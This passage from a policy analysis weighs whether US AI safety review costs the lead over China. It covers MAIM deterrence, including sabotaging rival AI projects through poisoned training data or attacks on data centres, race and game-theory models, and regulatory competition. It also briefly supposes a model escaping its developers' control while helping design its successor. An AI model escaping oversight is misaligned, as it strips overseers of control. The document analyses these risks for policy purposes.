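Scott Alexander reaches a similar conclusion in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. He writes that Edison, Ford and Gates got rich, but today every developed country has electricity, cars and computers, and none of these inventions made its country of origin ruler of the world. Alexander accepts that nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. He thinks AI is usually more like the stealth bomber, where America's rivals still had planes that were only slightly worse. By the same reasoning, a country two years behind in AI would still have AI, but a worse version.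 The exception is a sudden intelligence explosion, which could give the leader a century or more of new technology before anyone else could respond.

Alexander also argues, less convincingly, that such an explosion would create so much wealth that almost any ruler who was not a sadist could make people happy, so it would matter little whether the winner was American or Chinese. But wealth would not guarantee freedom. Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out repression, and that AI could remove this limit. If anyone does control superintelligence, people who fear a permanent dictatorship have good reason to care who it is.

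### Sabotage

A country that expects to lose everything may act before its rival finishes. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang build a theory of deterrence on this idea. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy. They argue that if one state makes a bid for dominance through AI, other states will disable its project, fearing either that it will succeed or that it will lose control of the AI.

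A rival could start by spying, then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. If that did not work, it could attack a data centre's power supply or cooling system and, as a last resort, use missiles. Burying a data centre would not solve the problem, because construction could take three to five times as long and rivals could interfere throughout. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that states are already in this position, whether they recognise it or not. They want governments to agree on what each level of attack would mean, build large data centres away from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a facility that only runs chatbots.

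If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, a lead becomes more dangerous to hold as it gets closer to being decisive. An extra month might let the leader reach that point, or it might prompt the other side to attack. They still want the United States to compete in chips, drones and the economic use of AI. But they reject a strategy with no restrictions, not even tests for dangerous weapons abilities, as "neither a credible nor a coherent strategy".

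MAIM has serious weaknesses. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks could reliably stop an AI project, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to prevent it. Two governments could also disagree about whether a training run was a bid for dominance, whereas a missile launch is usually easy to recognise.

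*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that better security could make MAIM less stable. If hackers and saboteurs could no longer reach a project, a rival could stop it only by threatening a missile attack. The historical evidence is also mixed on how far states will go to stop a rival. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. In the Cuban missile crisis, though, the United States accepted a real risk of nuclear war to get Soviet missiles removed.

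Sabotage is therefore uncertain, but people who argue from competition cannot assume that it will never happen. A government that announced it was about to gain permanent dominance would give its rivals a very strong reason to try it.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence show why the race is a bad idea. Supporters of a race assume that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that other governments understand this. If they are right, three dangers follow.

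- **War:** rivals have reason to attack or sabotage the project before it succeeds.
- **Loss of control:** a system that can defeat the world's armies could also defeat its owner, and the rapid progress needed to produce it would leave little time to develop safeguards.
- **Concentrated power:** the few people who control the system could use it against their own country's democratic institutions.

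A state could avoid the danger of war if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to work in secret, but satellites and spies would probably detect a project of that size. Its rivals might also hold back because they expected to win, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety. Even then, the lead would last only if rivals could not steal the results, and in that case they would have more reason to attack.

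Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a country could also pull ahead gradually. They consider this less likely to produce a decisive advantage, because rivals would see it coming and many of the improvements would spread to them. They conclude that both countries would prefer mutual restraint to a race, as long as each could trust the other to hold back.

The argument is persuasive against a national project to seize permanent dominance, but less so against an ordinary wish to stay ahead. Katzke and Futerman say that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Most opponents of review are not proposing a project to seize permanent dominance, but if they cite the prospect of it to show how much is at stake, they also have to acknowledge the dangers that come with it.

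### A dilemma for the competition argument

Alexander accuses many people of treating AI as just another technology when someone raises its dangers, but as a race for the future of the world when someone proposes a delay. A few months' lead makes little lasting difference to national power if AI is an ordinary technology. If AI is powerful enough for a few months' lead to be decisive, it is probably also hard to control. Hendrycks and colleagues think people would probably lose control if they let AI research run itself at full speed, even with the best existing safeguards.

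The two kinds of power do not have to go together. Someone can believe both that AI will suddenly become vastly more capable and that its makers will keep control, and Amadori and colleagues find this combination among people who expect one country to dominate. Alexander says that everyone he knows who expects a sudden leap also expects disaster, but his acquaintances are not a representative sample. Aschenbrenner expects very rapid progress and hopes that developers can keep AI under control, but he also calls the safety risks extreme, so his position gives little support to opponents of precautions.

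The dilemma also does not show that every kind of review is useful. If a model escapes its developers' control while it is helping to design its successor, a review before public release comes too late. The possibility of a sudden leap therefore supports rules on internal use, which are also the rules most likely to reduce the United States' lead. If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, a release review is still useful, because criminals can misuse a model that is good at hacking even if it is not superintelligent.

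### Cyber operations and other cases in between

The dilemma leaves out AI that is strong enough to change the military balance for a while but not to take over the world. In one such possibility, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "subnuclear dominance", a country might be able to destroy a rival's power grid with a cyberweapon, or defeat its army with better drones, while the rival's nuclear deterrent remained intact. Such an advantage could matter even if it lasted only a few months, and it would not require an uncontrollable AI.

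Cyber operations are the most plausible example of how a short lead could matter. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government could have used it to find unknown flaws in American infrastructure. Hackers who got into a network could leave hidden access behind and return long after the Americans had caught up. Operators of power grids and water systems sometimes take years to install security updates, so a country with a brief lead could do lasting damage. This is a better reason to value a lead of a few months than the prospect of permanent dominance, because Mythos Preview has already shown much of the ability such attacks require.

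The value of being ahead is a reason to avoid slowing the development of American models, but it does not count against every review. During a 30-day wait before release, American intelligence agencies could use the new model and defenders could fix the flaws it found. Anthropic gave its partners early access to Mythos Preview for the same purpose. An immediate release would have given criminals and foreign governments access at the same time as defenders. A month is too short to repair every old water system, but it is better than no warning. The advantage disappears if the examiners also keep the model from defenders, or if the law stops the developer from working on its next model.

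A lead could also grow gradually. Suppose American companies make progress 10 per cent faster than Chinese ones because their AI researchers are slightly better. They would gain 1.2 months a year, enough to make up for a one-month delay in ten months. After a decade, they would have added a year to their lead, which could bring a lasting commercial and perhaps military advantage. A rule that slowed American development by 10 per cent would leave American companies about 1 per cent slower than Chinese ones. So far, however, the lead has not grown this way.

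## When more risk is worth a better chance of winning

The last premise of the competition argument is that staying ahead is worth the extra danger of doing without review, but people who rely on it rarely say how much danger they would accept. If they estimated how much review lowers the chance of winning and how bad a rival's victory would be, they could calculate the most extra danger worth accepting.

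### A break-even calculation

Let a safe American win be worth 1, a catastrophe 0 and a safe Chinese win v, where winning means whatever advantage the person making the argument has in mind. If p is the American chance of winning, and the risk of catastrophe r is the same whoever wins, the race is worth this much to the United States:

(1 − r) × [p + (1 − p) × v]

Suppose that the chance of winning is 0.8 with review and 0.9 without it, and that the risk of catastrophe with review is 5 per cent. Let r be the risk without review, and let v be the value of a Chinese win on a scale where a catastrophe is 0 and winning is 1. If v is 0.5, the race is worth 0.95 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.855 with review and (1 − r) × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) = (1 − r) × 0.95 without it. Skipping review is then better only if r is below 10 per cent, twice the risk with review. If a Chinese win would be as bad as a catastrophe,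 v is 0. The race is then worth 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 with review and (1 − r) × 0.9 without it, and the limit on r rises to about 16 per cent.

The limits are much lower if review costs only two percentage points of the chance of winning:

| Value of a safe Chinese win (v) | Skipping review raises the chance from 80 to 90 per cent | Skipping review raises the chance from 80 to 82 per cent |
|---|---|---|
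| 0.9 (almost as good as an American win) | Pays if risk stays below 6.0% | Below 5.2% |
| 0.5 | Below 10.0% | Below 6.0% |
| 0 (as bad as a catastrophe) | Below 15.6% | Below 7.3% |
| −1 (as far below a catastrophe as an American win is above it) | Below 28.8% | Below 10.9% |

Nobody knows how to convert months of lead into a chance of winning, but a 30-day wait that cuts a seven-month lead to six may well belong in the right-hand column. Opponents of review can still win this argument by showing that review does not work. If skipping review raised the risk only from 5 to 5.1 per cent, skipping it would be worthwhile in every row. People in a third country who do not care which power wins have a v of 1, so no increase in risk is worth it for them.

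The calculation uses the same risk for China as for the United States. If China's risk is instead q, the race is worth p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − q)v. With v at 0.5 and q at 20 per cent, the limit on the American risk rises from 10 to 11 per cent. Even if a Chinese win were certain to end in catastrophe, the limit would be 15.6 per cent, the same as when v is 0. The claim that China would be reckless therefore helps opponents of review less than they might expect.

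China might also respond to an American decision to skip review by dropping its own precautions. The American chance of winning could then fall back to 80 per cent, leaving the United States with more risk and no better chance of winning. Researchers study such reactions using game theory, in which each side chooses its best reply to the other.

### How a race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work builds on. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. To each team, its own safe win is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and another team's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e is the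 "enmity" between the teams. Enmity is therefore 1 minus the v of the break-even calculation.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader, whose safety is s, is ahead of the second team by Δ. To win, the second team must cut its safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The leader therefore lowers its safety until the second team gains nothing by overtaking, which happens at s = Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.6 and accepts a 40 per cent risk of disaster. With a lead of 0.1 and the same enmity, the risk is 80 per cent. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can choose complete safety.

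Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss a law that binds only the leader, but its effects follow from their assumptions. If the law required a safety of 0.8 in the first example, the second team could win with a safety just below 0.5. The leader would lose, and the risk of disaster would rise from 40 to 50 per cent. If the law required complete safety, the second team would win with a safety of just under 0.7. The risk would fall to 30 per cent, but the leader would still lose. Within the model, then, the competition argument against such a law is correct. But a law that required complete safety from both teams would remove the risk and keep the leader in front.

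The formulas also give the average risk of disaster before anyone knows how capable the teams will turn out to be. The table assumes that capabilities vary by up to twice as much as a team can gain by dropping every precaution:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
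| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Teams take more risks when they are more hostile to each other, because losing is worse for them. Adding teams usually increases risk too, because the leader is more likely to have a close rival. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking for winning. Then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

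Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous in this model because teams that learn they are nearly tied cut safety the most. But when hostility and differences in capability are both small, the teams can be safer if every team's capability is public than if each knows only its own.

The number of teams matters for national policy because the United States has about five frontier developers racing both each other and China. A law that applies to all five stops them from gaining on each other by skipping precautions, even if it does nothing about Chinese developers.

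Sharing the prize would make losing less painful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every team to give part of an enormous profit to good causes. If the winner gives away half, and the losers regard those donations as only 20 per cent as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 0.5 falls to 0.28. A leader ahead by 0.3 would then choose complete safety. But this works only if the teams trust the winner to pay, and a winner with very powerful AI might be hard to take to court.

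### Luck and information

In the original model, the tiniest advantage in score settles the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. If two states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^−m(k₁ − k₂))

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity, and m measures how decisive a small advantage is. When m is 2, a state that is ahead by 0.1 wins 55 per cent of the time. When m is 20, it wins 88 per cent of the time. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners buys a larger increase in the chance of winning.

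Luck also changes the effect of information. When enmity is high, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only if the race is very decisive. In a less decisive race, states that learn they are far apart take fewer risks, and this outweighs the danger that states that learn they are close will cut corners on safety. If a lead of a few weeks in AI is not decisive, CAISI's published measurements of the gap with China could make the race safer.

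Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, and the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind. When American officials learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The episode shows how a false belief about a rival can speed up an arms race, but it is less informative about safety precautions, the subject of the model.

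The basic version assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser's tests are dangerous too, both states choose less safety, because each state's precautions slow only that state but protect both. This second version probably fits AI better, since a Chinese or American model can cause harm whether or not its maker is ahead.

### Frustrated laggards

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version it understands better, or wait. States have a reason to wait because a state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can use the technology without risk.

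A state that is hopelessly behind, or that doesn't much mind losing, waits. A lagging state is dangerous when it is hostile and close enough to win with a technology it does not yet understand. If it catches up, it can become more careful, because it can get the same performance more safely. A close race can therefore be safer than an unequal one. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the opposite is true when teams know each other's capabilities. The results differ because states in the newer model become safer as they learn, while teams in the older one make a single choice.

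An American safety review that shortened the country's lead could therefore raise or lower the danger, depending on how hostile Beijing is and whether China's models are good enough that taking more risk could let it win. China's models are close enough to America's for that, but its emphasis on adoption does not suggest that its government is desperate to win a race for superintelligence.

Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the total risk. In one of their examples, with fairly low enmity, both states always use their most powerful version if the chance of disaster on each attempt is below about 17 per cent, and neither uses it above about 20 per cent. Reducing the chance from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore tempt both to use a version they had avoided. Review could have this effect if officials treated a pass as permission to deploy a model much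 more widely. This would be less likely if the examiner could also refuse permission.

### When regulating a race helps

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, ask when a race needs regulation at all. They simulate a population of developers who copy whichever strategy earns the most. Unsafe developers move faster by a factor of S, but with some probability they suffer a setback and lose everything they have gained. When the prize is large and near, the results fall into three zones:

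- **Risk below 1 − 1/S:** developers cut corners, and they are better off on average for doing so. Regulation would only slow them down.
- **Risk between 1 − 1/S and 1 − 1/(3S):** they would be better off if everyone were safe, but they learn to be unsafe. Regulation helps.
- **Risk above 1 − 1/(3S):** unsafe developers fail so often that the others choose safety without a rule.

If cutting corners makes a developer 50 per cent faster, regulation helps when the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent. If it makes a developer only 5 per cent faster, the range is 5 to 68 per cent. Precautions that slow developers only slightly are therefore worth requiring at much lower risk. When the prize is far off, developers can be too cautious for their own good, and encouraging them to take risks may then raise their average earnings.

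The thresholds are a poor guide to catastrophic risk. Han and colleagues find that their results also hold when developers share the damage from a setback, but the worst outcome they consider is still that developers lose their gains, and nobody outside the race dies. A 30 per cent risk that companies might accept when they can lose only their profits may be unacceptable to a country whose citizens could be killed.

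Han's later overview, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), reports that penalising every unsafe developer suppresses useful innovation when the risk is low. Penalising only developers who have broken a voluntary promise avoids most of this harm and still reduces unsafe behaviour in the middle zone. The White House's Joint Commitment of September 2026 includes voluntary promises but has no announced penalties for breaking them.

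People may not behave like the simulated developers. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a similar game in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also increased the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

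The experimenters had predicted more caution at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no significant difference. Participants' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so, and they tended to take more risks when they were behind. The experimenters looked for these two patterns only after their predictions had failed, and the participants were not running companies or countries. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that warning competitors about a danger is enough to slow them down.

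### Weak rules that backfire

A poorly targeted rule can reduce safety even without a race. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. Each can pay to make the product safer, with the developer acting first. They share the revenue, which grows with safety.

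In the simplest version of the model, suppose that the developer and the specialist have equal costs, split the revenue equally and would each add one unit of safety without regulation, for a total of two. If a law requires the specialist to deliver a product with at least 1.6 units, the developer earns more by adding none, because the specialist has to make up the difference. The specialist stops at 1.6, so the product is less safe than it was before the law. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable requirements for both companies avoid this problem and can leave both better off, because each can count on the other's contribution.

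Most American proposals for review target frontier developers, so this result does not count against them. It is more relevant to China, where the filing rules leave a gap for open-weight models. Developers of those models could leave the safety work to whoever builds a chatbot on them. But the result comes from a model in which customers pay more for safer products. That is plausible for a hospital's software, but less so for protection against a pandemic that would mostly harm people other than the customer.

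### What the models cannot measure

All these models depend on numbers that nobody has measured. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that a state racing towards superintelligence runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. They base this on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extremely bad outcomes. These surveys record opinions about a technology that does not exist yet, and they don't estimate how much of the risk a government examiner could remove, which is the most important number in the break-even calculation.

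The models are more useful for showing which disagreements matter. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be almost as good as an American one should want review even if it removes little risk, while someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as a catastrophe needs better evidence that review works. The results also depend heavily on the assumption that safety measures slow development. If review shortens the lead by only a few days, as Scott Alexander estimates for light rules, a developer gains very little by cutting corners.

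Outsiders could begin to estimate the benefit of review if examiners recorded which dangerous faults they found and which of these the developer had missed. But how good or bad a rival's victory would be is partly a moral judgement, which testing cannot settle.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People who say a race is unavoidable often have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. In that game, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both sides race even though both would prefer that neither did. In a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone, each side does best by copying the other. Mutual restraint can therefore last if both sides expect it, and so can a race. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and argue that it describes a race to superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does. *The Tragedy of Productivity*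 (2025) notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the arming of states using both games.

The same race can be either game. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states choose between racing and a moratorium, which is a much stronger measure than review. Take two evenly matched states with moderate uncertainty about the technology. A state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 68 per cent. A racing winner causes a catastrophe 15 per cent of the time and a pausing winner never does. On the scale of the break-even calculation, the race is worth this much to each state:

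| Value of the rival's safe win | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.44 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.61 | Stag hunt |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.78 | Both pause, whatever the other does |

In the first row, a state gains by racing when its rival pauses (0.64 rather than 0.60). In the second, it loses slightly by racing (0.74 rather than 0.75), so neither state has a reason to break a mutual pause. The gain from racing disappears when the value of the rival's win rises above 0.43.

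A leader has a stronger case for pausing alone. If it would win 73 per cent of the time when both states are equally careful, and each values the other's win at 0.5, the leader does slightly better by pausing even if the laggard races. Pausing lowers its chance of winning to 56 per cent, but the reduction in risk outweighs that loss. This contradicts the bleak result for a one-sided law in *Racing to the Precipice*, mainly because luck still gives a careful leader a reasonable chance of winning. With a smaller difference in risk, however, the leader would do better by racing.

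States can also watch each other and respond, which a model of a one-off choice leaves out. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two AI companies that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady pace. When the better of the companies' AI systems gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low and each company reacts only to the current position, a race is the only stable outcome. If the risk is high, a permanent race is not stable. In between, both a race and mutual restraint are stable, as in a stag hunt. Companies can sustain restraint because each knows that if it speeds up, the other will too. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

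In their model, restraint means that the leading company waits for the one behind to catch up and so loses its lead, a drawback that supporters of review should not ignore. Restraint is also harder to keep up when companies can hide new AI models for a long time, because a company that cheats can get further ahead before anyone responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that openness usually makes a race more dangerous, but the teams they modeled choose only once and cannot punish cheating later.

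RAND has published work on both possibilities. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, combines the two games in one model, according to Roussel and colleagues. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that adding risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

### What the parties say they want

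Public statements give some clues about which game the parties think they are in. The useful ones indicate whether a government would still race if its rival stopped. The common complaint that a one-sided pause would help China does not distinguish the two games, because pausing alone while the other side races is a bad outcome in both.

Amodei would pause only if China verifiably joined, which fits a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon backed his September call to pace the frontier. But these are companies' views, and companies can want a truce with each other that their governments do not want with Beijing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to keep a long lead, is more pessimistic. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, quotes him as calling hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful".

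Trump's statements fit neither game, because someone who calls the dangers a hoax sees no catastrophe for restraint to prevent.

Beijing's position is harder to determine. The *Qiushi* essay of November 2026 suggests that its author sees a shared danger, but neither that essay nor the journal's earlier article rejecting a halt says China would hold back if the United States did. A government in a prisoner's dilemma also has good reason to talk as if it were in a stag hunt, because it gains most by continuing while its rival pauses. So friendly statements from either government are weak evidence of restraint unless the other side can check what is happening in the data centres.

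## Whether strict rules drive firms and customers abroad

The United States could keep the best AI models and still lose business to other countries. Opponents of review warn that developers might move to places with lighter rules and customers might switch to foreign products. The first risk is part of a wider, long-running debate among economists and lawyers about regulatory competition, in which governments adjust their rules to attract or keep companies, workers and investment.

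### Two views of regulatory competition

Charles Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, took a favourable view of competition between local governments. In his model, people move to the town whose taxes and public services suit them best, so towns have to offer what residents want, much as shops do. *Tiebout Model*, a commentary on the theory, stresses that he called the model "extreme" and chose restrictive assumptions on purpose. The model assumes that people can move freely, know exactly what every town offers, have many towns to choose from and don't have to live near a job. Frontier AI developers have much less choice, since few countries have enough chips and electricity for them.

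William Cary, a former chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in 1974 that Delaware had attracted large corporations by giving their managers more freedom at shareholders' expense, and that other states had loosened their own company laws to compete. He wanted federal minimum standards to stop this race to the bottom. But a company can incorporate in Delaware without moving any employees, while an AI developer that wanted to leave the United States might have to move researchers and data centres.

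Revesz (1997), in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, objected that a race to the bottom happens only under special conditions. People usually welcome competition between sellers, and a state in effect sells companies the right to operate on its territory. Revesz relies on a model by the economists Oates and Schwab, in which communities compete for investment by setting a tax and a pollution limit. Investment raises wages but brings pollution. Each community relaxes its limit until the extra wages are worth as much to residents as the clean air they give up. Relaxing it further would make residents worse off, so competition in the model produces the best standard.

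The result changes if a community taxes investment at more than the cost of the services it provides. It then gains revenue as well as wages from each new factory, so it allows too much pollution. If it subsidises investment instead, its pollution rules become too strict. Revesz also warns that a national rule on pollution may only shift the competition to other areas, such as worker safety.

Oates and Schwab assume that pollution stays where the factory is. Revesz treats pollution that crosses borders as a separate problem and a sound reason for central rules. The worst AI risks also cross borders, because a pandemic or a cyberattack can hurt people far from the developer. Suppose a review would cost the developer's home country $10 billion and prevent $30 billion of expected harm worldwide, a quarter of it at home. The country itself would avoid only $7.5 billion of harm, so a purely self-interested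 government would reject the review even if the developer had no intention of leaving.

### Evidence from labour and environmental rules

Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards*, followed 148 developing countries over 18 years and found that their labour standards tended to move together. They concluded that countries lower their standards in response to cuts elsewhere. The link was stronger for enforcement than for the laws, and competition was strongest among countries whose standards were already low.

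Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, consider such conclusions premature. Earlier studies did not separate responses to falling standards from responses to rising ones, so countries that improved together could be mistaken for evidence of a race to the bottom. They therefore used only cases in which a country's competitors had, on the whole, weakened union rights in practice, giving most weight to competitors that exported similar products in large volumes. In samples of 137 countries from 1985 to 2002 and 144 countries from 1994 to 2010, they found no evidence that countries weakened union rights in response.

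Their study covers competition for export markets, and they caution that competition for investment might work differently. Davies and Vadlamannati were interested in investment, which is closer to the question of where AI developers will locate, so their finding still deserves some weight. In *The Environment and Globalization*, Frankel (2003) surveyed research on environmental rules and found little statistical evidence that openness to trade sets off a race to the bottom.

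Competition might instead stop governments from raising standards. *Stuck In the Mud* (1997) proposed that global competition slows the improvement of environmental policy without causing a race to the bottom. In 1999, Gareth Porter (not Michael Porter) described some countries as "stuck at the bottom" because their governments would not raise standards for fear of losing out to rivals.

Regulatory chill, in which governments avoid raising standards for fear of rival countries, is hard to measure because nobody records the laws that governments decide not to pass. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi looked for it indirectly, reasoning that if fear of rivals holds standards down, a country should be more willing to improve its own standards after its rivals improve theirs. They found no such response.

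American resistance to AI review looks more like regulatory chill than a race to the bottom. Opponents have mostly tried to prevent new laws, such as California's SB 1047. President Trump revoked President Biden's testing order, but there has never been a federal review law to weaken. Some states have still passed new rules, with California, New York and Illinois all adopting transparency or audit requirements.

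It is also unclear how much of the resistance comes from fear of China. China has required approval for public chatbots since 2023. If lighter Chinese rules were the main obstacle in Washington, that requirement should have made American politicians more willing to legislate. Yet David Sacks criticised Biden's order as one-sided in 2025. He may have regarded the Chinese system, largely correctly, as censorship with little effect on frontier research. But many opponents might also resist review whatever China did.

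An American developer would gain little by moving abroad to escape a review of releases if the law covered every model sold in the United States. A company based in Singapore would have to pass the same review to reach American customers. A rule on training or internal use gives developers a better reason to leave, because they could do that work in a country without such a rule. They would still need advanced chips, though, and the U.S. government controls their export. Most of the world's advanced AI computing clusters are also in the United States, so a quick move would be difficult.

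### How a large market's rules spread

Strict rules sometimes spread to other places. In his 1995 book *Trading Up*, the political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's limits on car exhaust. Carmakers did not want to give up Californian buyers, so they built cleaner cars, and other states adopted similar limits. A company that already meets a strict standard may want the law to impose it on rivals, and Sacks suspects roughly this motive behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's calls for regulation.

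The legal scholar Anu Bradford describes the Brussels effect, in which companies apply EU rules worldwide even though no other government requires it. She sets five conditions for this to happen. The market must be too big to abandon, the regulator must be able to enforce its rules, and the government must want stricter standards than other governments. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move, such as consumers, and companies must find it impractical to make a different product for each market.

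The European market has been big enough to keep American developers. Abiri cites a Reuters report from May 2023 in which Sam Altman warned that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the coming AI Act. Altman dropped the threat within days. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice to help developers of general-purpose models comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, while Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty, but did not leave Europe.

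Companies that sign the safety chapter promise to report a powerful model's risks to the European Commission before launching the model. They do not have to wait for approval, so their signatures are weak evidence that they would accept a veto.

The EU's ability to enforce its rules is harder to judge, because the Commission has been able to fine these developers only since August 2026. Companies abroad would have reason to build their products around an American review's tests only if the examiner were much better funded than CAISI.

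Europe has become less willing to impose strict standards. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment to the AI Act had postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay was partly due to worry about European competitiveness and partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The Commission still gained its powers over general-purpose models in August, so the amendment is poor evidence that competition makes governments give up oversight of the most dangerous models. Abiri also describes how the United States has pushed its allies to regulate AI less, which suggests that a large market's influence can spread lax rules as well as strict ones.

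The AI Act easily meets the condition that rules target something that cannot move. It applies to models that companies offer in the EU, wherever they train them, and European consumers will not move abroad to get earlier access to a chatbot.

AI models meet the last condition only in part. Developers will rarely train a separate frontier model for Europe because training is so expensive, which means that safety measures built into training reach customers everywhere. But companies can easily vary release dates, features and filters by country. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU almost four months after its American launch in 2023. Apple's AI features reached European iPhones about five months after American ones, and in 2024 Meta withheld the image-processing versions of its Llama models from Europe.

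These delays show that strict rules can leave customers without new products. They are weaker evidence about safety review, because Google and Meta were dealing with privacy law, including the GDPR, which app developers also complained about, and Apple blamed a law on competition in digital markets.

An American waiting period would probably affect release dates in much the same way. If the law covered only releases in the United States, a developer could launch a model in Europe or Asia while the American examiner was still testing it. That would protect foreign sales but defeat much of the law's purpose, since criminals could use the model from abroad to attack American networks. If the law covered American companies' releases worldwide, foreign customers would have to wait, and some might try a Chinese model in the meantime.

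### Who uses Chinese models

Many American companies already use Chinese models. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House Select Committee on China investigated the trend for seven months and published a joint report in November. The committees' Republican chairmen found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as capable as the leading models. They also found that much of this use is hard to track.

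IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes the three companies the committees examined. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot AI model. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

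The chairmen compare this with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace. DoorDash's experience suggests that software is easier to replace. The company estimated that replacing one model inside a larger system would take six months, but that it could switch models almost immediately for most of its other uses.

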